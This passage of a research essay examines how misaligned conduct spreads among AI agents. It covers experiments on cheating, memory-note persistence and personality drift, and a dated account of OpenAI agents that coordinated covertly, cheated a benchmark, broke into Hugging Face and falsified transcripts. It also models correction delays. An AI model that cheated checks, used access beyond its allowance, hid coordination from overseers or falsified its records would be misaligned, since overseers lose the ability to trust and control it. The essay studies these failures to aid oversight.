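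Little in this experiment suggests that the second agent's values changed. It began with an ordinary prompt and acted on an instruction it found in its own notes. It attempted the action in 72% of the replays where the circumstances suited the action and in 32% of those where they no longer did, which suggests that it was often just following the note. But an organisation that runs a succession of agents on one memory would still see a lasting change in conduct, because the deviation stays in the memory and each new agent picks it up there.

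Deleting the memory store may not be enough. Without the memory tool, the first agent wrote the goal to an ordinary file in 74% of sessions, and the whole sequence still succeeded in 11% of runs. An AI auditor that screened each note before storage cut the success rate from 58% to 27%. It caught openly harmful notes more often than notes that looked like ordinary working rules.

Vaid's agents, by contrast, passed on very little of their cheating through written notes. The difference is probably that Das and colleagues gave the first agent a goal and searched for prompts that made the transfer work, while Vaid's agents had only copied a cheat and had no similar reason to leave instructions. Das and colleagues claim only that such transfers can happen.

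### Personality tests before and after a game

The study that comes closest to measuring values is *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (Chang, Luss and colleagues, 2026). Groups of three agents played five rounds of a game such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which a player can gain by betraying the others but everyone does better by cooperating. The agents chatted before each decision. Before and after the game, each one answered yes-or-no questions that measured 12 traits, such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism (a willingness to manipulate others). The study covered more than 3,500 games with four models.

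In some games, all three players had the same neutral prompt. In others, one player's prompt told it to win by any means, another's asked it to value cooperation, and the third's was neutral. The study tracked the neutral player. Agreement with Machiavellian statements rose by 36 percentage points for Meta's Llama 3.3 in the mixed groups and by a statistically insignificant 6 points in the uniform ones. For DeepSeek V3.2, it rose by 25 points in the mixed groups and 14 in the uniform ones. Competition alone therefore changed DeepSeek's answers, and at most the extra 11 points can be due to the other players' different prompts. The other two models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 2.5, showed little or no drift towards manipulation, and Qwen's manipulation scores fell.

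Chang and colleagues tried reminding the agent of its instructions by repeating the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) before every reply, but the drift got worse. Llama's rise in Machiavellianism grew from 36 to 45 points, and Qwen's small fall became a rise of 7. The researchers attribute this partly to the prompt leaving out traits such as agreeableness, which the model had shown without being told. Each repetition may also have encouraged competition, because the prompt told the model that it was a competitive game player.

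Adding statements that expressed the model's own earlier traits worked much better, cutting Llama's rise to 4 points. A reminder seems to help only if it names what is changing, which a general set of rules often doesn't do.

Even this result doesn't prove that the agents' values changed. They answered the second questionnaire with the whole game still in the conversation, and nobody tested them again in a fresh one. The researchers leave open whether the agents' underlying preferences changed or only their surface strategies.

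### Resistance, warnings and silent example

Some models rarely copy deviations. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every one of Vaid's cases. But resistance can vary among models from the same developer. In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied one kind of cheat in 52–85% of its submissions, depending on how many examples it saw, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. Opus 4.7 often copied a cheat that looked like ordinary testing code, but it copied one that looked out of place less than a fifth of the time. Many smaller models copied almost nothing, perhaps because they couldn't make the cheat work.

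An agent can resist a deviation itself, but its team may work around it. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set up teams of agents as a consultancy that advised businesses. When some agents refused to help with a harmful proposal, the others stopped e-mailing them and carried on. The teams' final proposals followed the developer's ethical guidelines less closely than a single agent's did.

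Warnings were more effective. When Vaid added one cheater to a team's record, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A chat message from an honest agent that named the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. In the large networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that adding a brief warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's standing instructions made it almost immune to their messages, which could be quite effective without the warning.

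However, a warning has to come early. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record had already marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat carried no mark. An honest agent's objection made almost no difference when it was attached to the agent's code in the record. The experimenter's prompts produced the warnings, so these results don't show that honest agents would speak up unasked.

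Openly encouraging an agent to break a rule can make it less likely to do so. Laurmaa's *AI agents fall for peer group pressure* describes a test by the security company Check Point, where he works as an engineer. An agent had to write a financial report but could not open the folder that held a file it needed. Ten scripted teammates posted updates on a shared board. When the teammates argued for opening the folder or asked for a favour in return, violations fell from 33% to between 9% and 17%. Violations rose when teammates first promised to obey and later reported, without argument, that they had opened the folder. The rate was 44% when no teammate broke that promise, 74% when four did and 98% when eight did.

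This fits one of Vaid's results, in which the cheater's chat message recommending the cheat made no difference (53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without it). It fits less well with the idea-spreading experiments, where open persuasion worked, although an automated search had selected the most persuasive messages for those. Check Point sells products that monitor agents, and its test used one unnamed model and a scenario tuned so that about half the runs would break the rule. The direction of the effect is therefore more informative than its size.

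The agent in that test committed more than 400 violations after such a change of course. It never mentioned its teammates in any of them, and in about 90% it gave no explanation. Investigators who relied on the agent's own account would miss the cause, and detection would take longer. They would find the cause in the messages the agent had read.

### From rounds to hours

None of these studies reports how many minutes or hours a deviation took to spread, and only some looked for an effect after the influence had ended.

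| Study | What it counts | Check after the influence ended |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid | Five rounds | New problem, with the conversation or only notes carried over |
| Hu and colleagues | Links in a chain | Later agents, with the original source gone |
| Wu and colleagues | One handover | None |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues | 30 turns, or up to ten links | Questions about the belief in a new session |
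| Das and colleagues | Up to 100 sessions | Later agents, with the note still in memory |
| Chang and colleagues | Five rounds | Questionnaire in the same conversation |
| Laurmaa | Teammates that changed course | None |

Converting these counts into hours requires assuming how often agents read one another's work. If a round lasts ten minutes, doubling every two rounds means doubling every 20 minutes. If agents look at the shared record once a day, the same doubling takes two days. A hundred one-minute sessions take less than two hours if run back to back, but almost five months at one per working day.

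A doubling time of hours or less is thus a reasonable guess for agents that run continuously and read one another's output as it appears, but no experiment has measured it. The people who run the agents can choose how often the agents read one another's output, so the doubling time is partly a design decision. Estimates in actual hours have to come from dated records of real events, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

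## A dated case: the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026

In July 2026, several hundred OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they found a place to leave each other messages and organised the attack there. Both the agents and the responders left dated records, so the case can provide timings in hours, which the experiments lack.

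Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which includes a list of events with times to the minute. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) went to OpenAI's offices to study the agents' messages and written reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

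The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack a given program through one specified weakness. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could all fetch software from a shared internal store. They discovered that they could also write entries there, which they used as a message board. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

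### Two sets of dates

The table combines dates from both reports, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date (2026) | Agents | Institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first note, asking others for a missing file | |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the store | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
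| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents brings the store down | OpenAI opens a security incident and takes the store offline |
| 6–7 July | | A clean store goes online on 6 July, and tests resume on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents start new boards, including the main one at about 23:00 | |
| 9 July | By 02:00, 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages; by about 03:00, agents have a general way to cheat | |
| 11 July | About 700 agents join the attack on Hugging Face | |
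| 13 July | The remaining agents lose access | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert sounds at 12:03, and staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | | OpenAI discloses its part |
| 29 July | | Outside investigators arrive at OpenAI |
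| 26 August | | Both reports appear |

### How fast the agents moved

The main board began when an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked others for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted, so the number had doubled about every half hour. Six hours after the start, the number was 76, which means the doubling time had lengthened to nearly six hours. About 1,200 agents had taken part by 13 July, partly because OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July.

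These figures support step 2 of the argument only roughly. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of individual messages. The figures also count agents that posted on the board, and posting was not itself cheating, although OpenAI had not allowed it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share took part.

The share of agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face is a clearer measure. On the morning of 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part. One agent then posted a working way to get data out of the company's servers, and the share rose above 90% the same day. Agents that arrived during this period soon joined. These figures come from an AI classifier, and some of the agents counted may have helped only briefly.

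It is harder to say how much of this was contagion. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes used improvised message channels during the research model's training, and that training had rewarded them for it. In one training run, serious cases, such as sharing data that agents were not meant to share, became much more common over time. Two boards also appeared separately on 8 July, about five hours apart. This looks like many copies of one model with the same habit. Agents also had good reason to give up on most of the tasks they discussed, since 93% of those tasks were among the 198, out of 898 in the test, that no model has ever solved.

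But a shared habit doesn't explain why hundreds of agents turned to the same target within hours. They also needed the board, where agents posted stolen credentials, working methods and assignments. One agent noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI also lists messages between agents among the causes. Without a comparison group of agents that lacked a board, nobody can say how much each cause contributed.

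A false belief shaped the attack too. Greenblatt (2026), in a shorter post with the same title, reports that within four hours agents had a cheat that worked on any ExploitGym task. But they had read a paper about the test and concluded that an automatic scorer would inspect their records and fail anyone who had obtained the answer improperly. OpenAI had no such check, so the cheat would have passed. The agents spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Knowing that there was no check would have removed that motive, but not their willingness to cheat or to break into another company.

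The deviation also outlasted the agents that began it. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator control. Wijk and colleagues noticed that another later group had rediscovered the board and adopted its practice of signing messages. The store passed the deviation to later agents, much as the memory notes did in the experiment by Das and colleagues.

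### Where the delay arose

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, 69 days after the first note on 12 May. As far as OpenAI reports, nobody noticed the notes for the first 14 days. Staff then saw them but did not respond until 5 July, 40 days later. Three days after the response, the agents had a new board, which ran for almost 11 days before an alert led staff to stop the tests. OpenAI took about a day to link that alert to Hugging Face.

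Deliberation accounts for very little of the 40 days, since nobody was hearing evidence or waiting for an independent reviewer. One team had seen the board in late May, but OpenAI writes that even in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know of it or understand what it meant. The equivalent at a journal or court would be a complaint that was never properly filed. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did with its observation.

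The alert of 27 June reached on-call staff who could act on it. They investigated, traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised board, and advised that the test could continue. Their decision was wrong in hindsight, but they made it quickly, so a faster procedure would not have helped at this point. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The response of 5 July was also quick. About five and a half hours after opening the incident, OpenAI had a clean store online, with the known weaknesses blocked and the old messages gone. These were containment measures, and nobody had yet established why the agents kept looking for ways to communicate. Tests resumed on 7 July, and within a day agents were back on the internet and writing to one another. OpenAI identified the role of training only in its later investigation. Spending more time on the cause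 before restarting the tests might have prevented the attack, so OpenAI may have deliberated too little in this case.

Stopping the test in June might not have been enough. The model had learned the habit in training, and a new board appeared less than three days after OpenAI wiped the old one. Unless OpenAI had also changed the model or closed every shared channel, the agents might have started again in the next test.

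Hugging Face acted sooner than OpenAI. It cut off the agents on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its servers. By then the attack had already lost most of its force, because a large group of agents, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. The investigators could not determine why.

OpenAI and Hugging Face each held evidence that the other needed. Hugging Face suspected from the start that an AI agent was acting on its own, but it learned whose agent it was only in the week of 20 July, according to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*. By then it had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about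 its own data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had seen the name of OpenAI's file store in its own investigation.

Tips from insiders expose many workplace frauds, but no agent in this incident told a person what was happening. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts (full records of an agent's actions and reasoning) and found three to six agents that considered doing so, but none that tried.

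Staff began stopping the tests within about five and a half hours of the alert on 19 July. OpenAI had blocked new ExploitGym runs by 20 July, and it stopped all use and training of the research model on 25 July, while the inquiry was still under way. The reports came out 37 days after OpenAI made the link, but the long inquiry did not delay containment. This counts against step 4, at least for stopping a spread.

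In June the test kept running because nobody thought a stop was required. OpenAI has since changed that rule. Its monitoring system should now notify staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also claims that its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but this is its own estimate of how the system would have performed in an incident it had already studied.

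One incident can't show how often people fail to act on early signs. When a team sees a strange message, passes it on and stops the test, there is usually no public report, so published cases tend to be the failures.

### Six days on site

The outside inquiry began with a planned two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to 31 July. OpenAI invited the investigators back for 5–6 August and again for 15–16 August, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted computing credits worth about $400,000.

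OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid it. Six had close counterparts in a list METR had already published, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. The investigators could not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or how well OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation had worked. They also could not run the research model, which OpenAI had made inaccessible even to its own researchers.

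These limits matter for the question of delay. The staff sighting in May fell outside the agreed dates, and the handling of the June alert fell outside the agreed questions, so the account of both rests on OpenAI's word. OpenAI says it hired advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that much of the commentary asked about these omissions, including why OpenAI had not stopped the tests once it discovered the board.

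The return visits gave the investigators a more complete set of transcripts. On the first two, they worked mainly with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. To check how complete the set was, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 that concerned Hugging Face, they could trace only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 99 to an agent.

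The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, the recorded output of a command was not what the command had produced. All the examples they found were small and obvious tests, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. A report published after the first visit would have rested on a minority of the evidence and left this out. In this case, the extra weeks did make the findings more reliable, because the investigators had fuller data and looked again.

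Still, the investigators spent some of the four weeks between the first visit and publication waiting for OpenAI. The company had drafts for roughly nine days in all, with the longest stretch from the night of 7 August to 12 August. It used part of those nine days to repeat the completeness check and gather more transcripts.

### AI agents reading AI agents

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens (words or pieces of words) long, far more than three people could read. The investigators used agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them, classify behaviour and write summaries, which came to well over a thousand pages. The investigators checked samples by hand but often had to defer to the agents' conclusions.

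Those agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to side with the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

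GPT-5.6 Sol was itself involved in the incident, though it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had deliberately misled them, and that they have no specific evidence that it did. An unintentional bias shared with the other agents would be enough to distort the findings, since a reviewer may excuse conduct it is inclined to. Their conclusions about motives and deception are therefore weaker than their message counts, which came largely from matching text patterns.

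They defend the method by saying that reading the material without AI would have been completely infeasible in the days they had. A commenter on the forum LessWrong asked why they hadn't used another company's model, and they do not say in their report whether they could have. Using one would have been an easy improvement, at least in principle.

### Objections and defence

Other readers went further in comments on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and objected that the investigators had no access to the model behind most of the activity. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent at all, since OpenAI could remove text and decline to invite the same people next time. This commenter praised the investigators' work but blamed OpenAI's terms.

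The objection about independence is largely right by the definition used here, under which the party under review must not choose, pay, limit or edit the reviewer. OpenAI let the investigators in, set limits on their questions and could remove non-public information from their text. It paid them no fee but supplied the computing credits they needed. Wijk and colleagues say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The removals they note include some context on how the research model was trained and used.

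The investigators' main defence is that OpenAI was forthcoming. It shared more than a thousand transcripts that it said were unredacted, let them question nine researchers in some depth, and invited them back when they found gaps. They think the inquiry sets a strong precedent. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

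The two reports differ on one substantive point, which suggests that the outside inquiry did not simply repeat OpenAI's account. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside the scope of their inquiry.

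One critic wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has, with laws compelling companies to cooperate after serious incidents. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that California's new law on advanced AI did not even require OpenAI to report the attack.

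## When delay defeats correction

According to step 3 of the argument, correction fails when it lags far behind a deviation's spread. OpenAI's case can be judged without a precise definition of "far behind", because staff took 40 days to act on agents' messages, while the number of contributors to a later message board doubled about every half hour. Closer cases need an exact test, and the result depends on the kind of correction.

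### Counting in doublings

If the number of affected agents doubled every hour, one would become about a thousand in ten hours. In a population of only 1,000, growth slows before then because affected agents increasingly meet others that already have the deviation. Under logistic growth, the standard model of this slowdown, the deviation reaches half the agents after ten hours and 99% after about 17.

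In the early phase, one case grows to 2^(T/D) cases during a delay of T, where D is the doubling time. The growth depends only on the ratio T/D, so a ten-day delay with daily doubling produces the same number of cases as a ten-hour delay with hourly doubling, about 1,000. Halving either the delay or the speed of the spread cuts that number to about 32.

If a court cut its delay from ten months to ten days, it would not prevent any cases in this population, because the deviation would have reached every agent on the first day. Affected agents would have less time to do harm, which could matter a great deal, but only a decision within the first hours would limit the spread.

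### Responding to an old count

Many corrections are continuous: someone measures a problem and responds in proportion to its size. By the time the response takes effect, the measurement is out of date. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, describes this with a short equation:

dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − T)

Here x is the size of the deviation, a is its growth rate and k is the strength of the correction. The correction at any moment depends on the deviation's size a time T earlier. With no delay, the deviation shrinks whenever k is larger than a.

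With a delay, that is no longer enough. Kunisch and Rodrigues (2025), in *Stabilization of Nonautonomous Linear Parabolic Equations with Inputs Subject to Time-Delay*, give the longest delay at which a correction of strength k still works:

T = arccos(a/k) / √(k² − a²)

This limit is provably always below 1/a, so no choice of k can contain the deviation if a times T is 1 or more. Since a is 0.69 divided by the doubling time, the delay T has to be under about 1.44 doubling times.

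Even that is only possible when the correction barely outweighs the growth. The limit falls as the correction gets stronger:

| Strength of correction (k/a) | Longest workable delay, in doubling times | The same, if the deviation doubles hourly |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.35 | 81 minutes |
| 1.5 | 1.09 | 65 minutes |
| 2 | 0.87 | 52 minutes |
| 5 | 0.40 | 24 minutes |
| 10 | 0.21 | 13 minutes |

A small example shows why stronger correction makes things worse. Suppose a deviation doubles every hour, and the correctors then subtract some multiple of a reading that is three hours old. The first readings are 1, 2, 4 and 8. If the correctors subtract 1.5 times the old reading, the deviation reaches 80 by the seventh hour and keeps growing. If they subtract six times the old reading, the next values are 10, 8, −8 and −64. The correctors keep subtracting after the deviation has gone, because they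 are using readings from when it was still growing. No multiple between 1.5 and six brings the deviation under control either.

A negative x means that the deviation now runs the other way. For example, x could measure how overeager a group of agents is to delete files. If managers keep tightening instructions in response to old reports, the agents may end up refusing to delete anything, and they may copy this refusal from one another too.

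The median US federal appeal takes 9.9 months. A correction with that delay could contain only a deviation that takes about seven months or more to double. On OpenAI's July message board, the deviation initially doubled every half hour. At that rate, a correction could have contained it only with a delay of 43 minutes or less.

### What the limit assumes

The equation assumes a constant growth rate, an unlimited population, a fixed delay and a correction that responds only to the deviation's past size. The last assumption matters most, because correctors who also respond to the trend can tolerate a longer delay. Mirkin's course notes, *Time Delays in Control Systems* (2024), derive the same limit for a purely proportional correction and show that reacting to the rate of change as well raises it from 1 to at most 2, or from 1.44 doubling times to at most 2.9.

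Prediction can in principle remove the limit. Engineers have used it since 1957, when Otto Smith proposed a controller that contains a model of the system and responds to the model's forecast instead of a delayed measurement. Smith's original design usually fails for systems in which deviations grow on their own, but later versions handle these. Kunisch and Rodrigues also rely on prediction.

However, a forecast depends on its estimate of the growth rate, and errors in that estimate compound with every doubling. If correctors overestimate the growth rate by 10%, their forecast is about 10% too high after 1.44 doublings and twice the true figure after ten. Growth rates among agents are still so uncertain that a forecast ten doublings ahead would be little more than a guess.

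Because the number of affected agents can't go below zero, a large enough correction can end a spread at any delay by reaching every affected agent. But the correctors have to find them all, and if the number has doubled ten times since the last count, there are about a thousand times as many as were counted.

### Catching each case in time

Correctors can also isolate affected agents one by one. Suppose an affected agent passes the deviation on at a steady rate a, and correctors isolate it at a time T after it was affected. By then it has affected aT others on average. If aT is below 1, each generation of cases is smaller than the one before, and the spread dies out. The delay T must therefore be shorter than 1/a, which is again 1.44 doubling times, although this correction works quite differently.

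Epidemiologists use a more general version of this rule. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) examines when isolating people with symptoms is enough to stop an outbreak. The answer depends on R0, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune, and θ, the share of those infections that happen before symptoms appear or come from people who never have symptoms. Even perfect, immediate isolation works only when R0 times θ is below 1, meaning that a case infects, on average, fewer than one other person while showing no symptoms.

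SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, met this condition easily. In Hong Kong each case infected two to four others, and at most 11% of those infections happened before the infecting patient had symptoms, so a case caused at most 0.44 infections before it was visible. For smallpox the figure could be as high as 2, and health workers would have to trace and quarantine contacts as well as isolate patients. An estimated 30–50% of influenza infections and more than 80% of HIV infections happen before the infecting person has symptoms. HIV is not especially infectious, but it takes years to make people ill, so isolating patients with symptoms would have done little to stop it, which shows that even a slow spread can defeat correction if detection is slower.

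Fraser and colleagues assume ideal conditions, but their formula also covers delays. Any wait between symptoms and isolation raises θ, because θ then includes infections that occur during the wait. Incomplete isolation has a similar effect. At the upper end of the SARS estimates, isolating 90% of patients would have been enough to control the outbreak, but isolating 75% would not.

For agents, detection takes the place of symptoms, so a deviation that nobody notices has a θ of 100%. Contact tracing may be easier among agents than among people, because a complete log shows which agents read a message, whereas patients have to remember whom they met. According to Fraser and colleagues, tracing can cut transmission by a further factor of up to four when isolation is more than 90% effective, and can partly make up for late isolation.

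When correctors have to choose between acting early and acting thoroughly, the limited evidence favours acting early. *An approach to and web-based tool for infectious disease outbreak intervention analysis* simulated outbreaks of measles, norovirus and influenza, and found that a control measure's starting time affected the outcome more than its effectiveness did. But an early start doesn't always help, since none of the measures made most of the simulated measles outbreaks much smaller.

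### The condition for growth among agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, apply similar mathematics to teams of agents. In their model, an error can pass along each link between agents once per round. In its early stage it grows if

β × ρ(A) > δ

where β is the probability that an agent picks up the error from one affected neighbour in a round, and δ is the probability that an affected agent drops it in a round. The term ρ(A) measures how connected the network is. If every agent hears from d others, it equals d.

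To estimate these numbers, the researchers ran teams of agents in six software frameworks and, in each, planted an outdated notice about a data source in one agent's instructions. In five of the six, every agent ended up relying on the notice, including in teams where one agent was assigned to review the others' work. The estimates of β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92. The estimates of δ ranged from 0 to 0.025, so agents that adopted the error almost never dropped it on their own.

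At the lowest β, if each agent hears from three others, the number of affected agents roughly doubles every round. Even if correctors make every affected agent drop the error at the end of each round, the error keeps spreading, because each agent has already passed it to 1.1 others on average and corrected agents can pick it up again. A delay of a single round is therefore too long in such a network, and its designers would have to cut links or make agents less ready to believe one another.

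Xie and colleagues call their condition a heuristic and warn against treating it as a calibrated predictor of risk. In a chain where messages pass only one way, for example, ρ(A) is zero, so the condition predicts no growth even though an error can still reach the last agent. The planted notice introduced a false belief, so the experiment provides little evidence of how readily agents would give up a value deviation.

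How far an error spread depended heavily on where it started. In two frameworks where all messages pass through one central agent, an error planted in that agent reached the whole team, while one planted in an outer agent reached only 10% of the team in one framework and 16% in the other. Correctors who have time to check only one agent should check the central one.

### Late corrections and settled beliefs

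Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections reverse less, because later steps of a project build on an early mistake and a correction then contradicts a series of consistent results. As evidence, they report that the error had contaminated an average of 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9 rounds when they intervened at the second, fourth and sixth steps of a task. These figures measure how much work a late correction would have to undo, but the researchers did not report how often late corrections succeed.

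Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, offer more direct evidence. They gave 30 simulated agents a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston. At each step, an agent without the belief learned how many of its neighbours held it and decided whether to adopt it, and an agent with the belief decided whether to keep it. They then added permanent believers until the rest of the group was convinced, and afterwards removed the permanent believers.

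Every agent still held the belief after the last permanent believer had gone, because an agent surrounded by believers almost never gave it up. This is hysteresis, where a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions. The gap between the pressure needed to establish a belief and the pressure needed to maintain it was widest for the least plausible claims. These took the most pressure to establish but then lasted as well as the others.

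Removing the agent that started a deviation may be enough to stop it early on. If an institution takes too long to identify and remove that agent, the others may continue the deviation without it.

The result comes mainly from experiments on one small model, though a second model and a second type of claim gave similar results. But the second model showed no gap for a plausible claim. Nobody tried to talk the agents out of the belief, so the study shows only that the belief survived without support, and good evidence might still overturn it. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, a single session sometimes recognised an old note as hostile and stopped others from following it.

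An effective correction also has to stop agents from using the error. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into single claims, compares them with a record of confirmed facts and sends false ones back to their author. It kept the error out of the final result in 89–94% of runs, depending on how strictly it checked, compared with 32% when agents only reviewed their own work. When the filter still checked claims but no longer blocked false ones, the figure fell to 3%, about the same as with no defence.

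The filter was also slow. A successful task took about 150 seconds in the filter's fastest mode and 218 in its strictest, compared with 92 when agents reviewed their own work. The filter relied on a collection of facts that the researchers had put together, and nobody would have such a collection ready for a new kind of deviation.

### Fewer links, less reliable answers

Designers can lengthen the doubling time instead of shortening the delay, most obviously by letting agents talk to fewer others. But agents talk to one another partly to catch mistakes. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) work out how many links a network needs for accuracy and how many it can have before errors multiply.

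Each agent takes a majority vote between its own answer and its neighbours' answers. If each answer is right 65% of the time and the errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time. But links also spread errors. The average number of agents that one affected agent affects is its number of links, times the expected exposures per link while it holds the error, times the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. That product has to stay below 1 to contain the error.

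In an example with 32 agents and 0.12 exposures per link, a network can be both accurate and safe if exposed agents adopt the error a third of the time and each agent has 16 to 24 links. If exposed agents adopt the error two-thirds of the time, the upper limit falls to 12 links, below the minimum of 16, so no network can be both.

Faster correction allows more links, because in this model exposures per link are proportional to how long an agent holds the error before someone corrects it. If correction took half as long, the upper limit in the second case would rise from 12 links to 24, and the designers could again have the 16 they need. A slow institution therefore makes the agents less accurate even when nothing goes wrong, because it limits them to fewer links than they need.

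The trade-off disappears if each agent has a fixed amount of communication to divide among its neighbours. Each added link then weakens the others, and in the simplest version of the model the number of links doesn't affect how fast an error grows early on. Designers who cut links without limiting messages may gain less than they expect, because the agents may write more to their remaining neighbours.

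The researchers tested how deviations spread, using six copies of the model Grok 4.3 and 36 invented tasks. One agent received a false answer. It convinced 0.67 neighbours on average when it had two, and 1.67 when it had five. The share convinced was one-third in both cases, so the extra harm came entirely from the larger number of neighbours. But the agents had been told how reliable each source was, and they followed those figures in all 420 decisions. The test therefore shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not how gullible agents are in ordinary use.

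Niu and colleagues did not test how cutting links affects accuracy, and the calculation assumes that agents' errors are independent. If the agents share an underlying model, 16 neighbours may provide far fewer than 16 independent opinions, and cutting links would reduce accuracy less than the calculation suggests.

The arrangement of links matters as well as their number. In experiments by Banerjee and Moghaddas, an average of 67% of agents ended up holding a belief in networks where an agent's neighbours were mostly linked to one another, compared with 43% in random networks with the same number of links. Agents usually needed several neighbours to persuade them, and in a close-knit group they hear the same claim from many neighbours.

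### What a late correction can still do

Step 3 is true in a narrower form. A correction that responds gradually to a spread will fail to contain it if the delay exceeds about 1.44 doubling times, or roughly twice that if the correction also responds to the trend. A complete halt works at any delay because it stops growth altogether. The delay only determines how many agents are affected before the halt.

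OpenAI's new rule allows up to an hour between finding concerning activity and pausing it. At the speed of the July message board, the number of affected agents would double twice in that hour, and a gradual correction would then be too late. A pause could still stop the number at about four times its size when monitoring found the activity, but only if it closed every channel, and it would not correct the agents already affected.

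Slow procedures can still prevent the next outbreak. They can change the rules, retrain the model or remove the links along which a deviation spread, each of which lowers the growth rate a. They can also shorten the delay next time. During the SARS epidemic in Hong Kong, people with symptoms reached hospital sooner as the weeks passed, after the authorities urged them to report early. *Societal Learning in Epidemics*, a study of SARS in Singapore, uses "societal learning" for the processes that changed how quickly patients were isolated.

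An inquiry into the cause is quick enough if it finishes before the next outbreak of the same kind, so the time between outbreaks matters here, rather than the doubling time. A ten-month inquiry is quick enough if the next outbreak is two years away. At OpenAI, agents set up a new message board less than three days after staff had wiped the old one. No inquiry into the cause could have finished in that time, so the tests would have had to stay off until an inquiry was complete.

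## What deliberation adds, and what hurry costs

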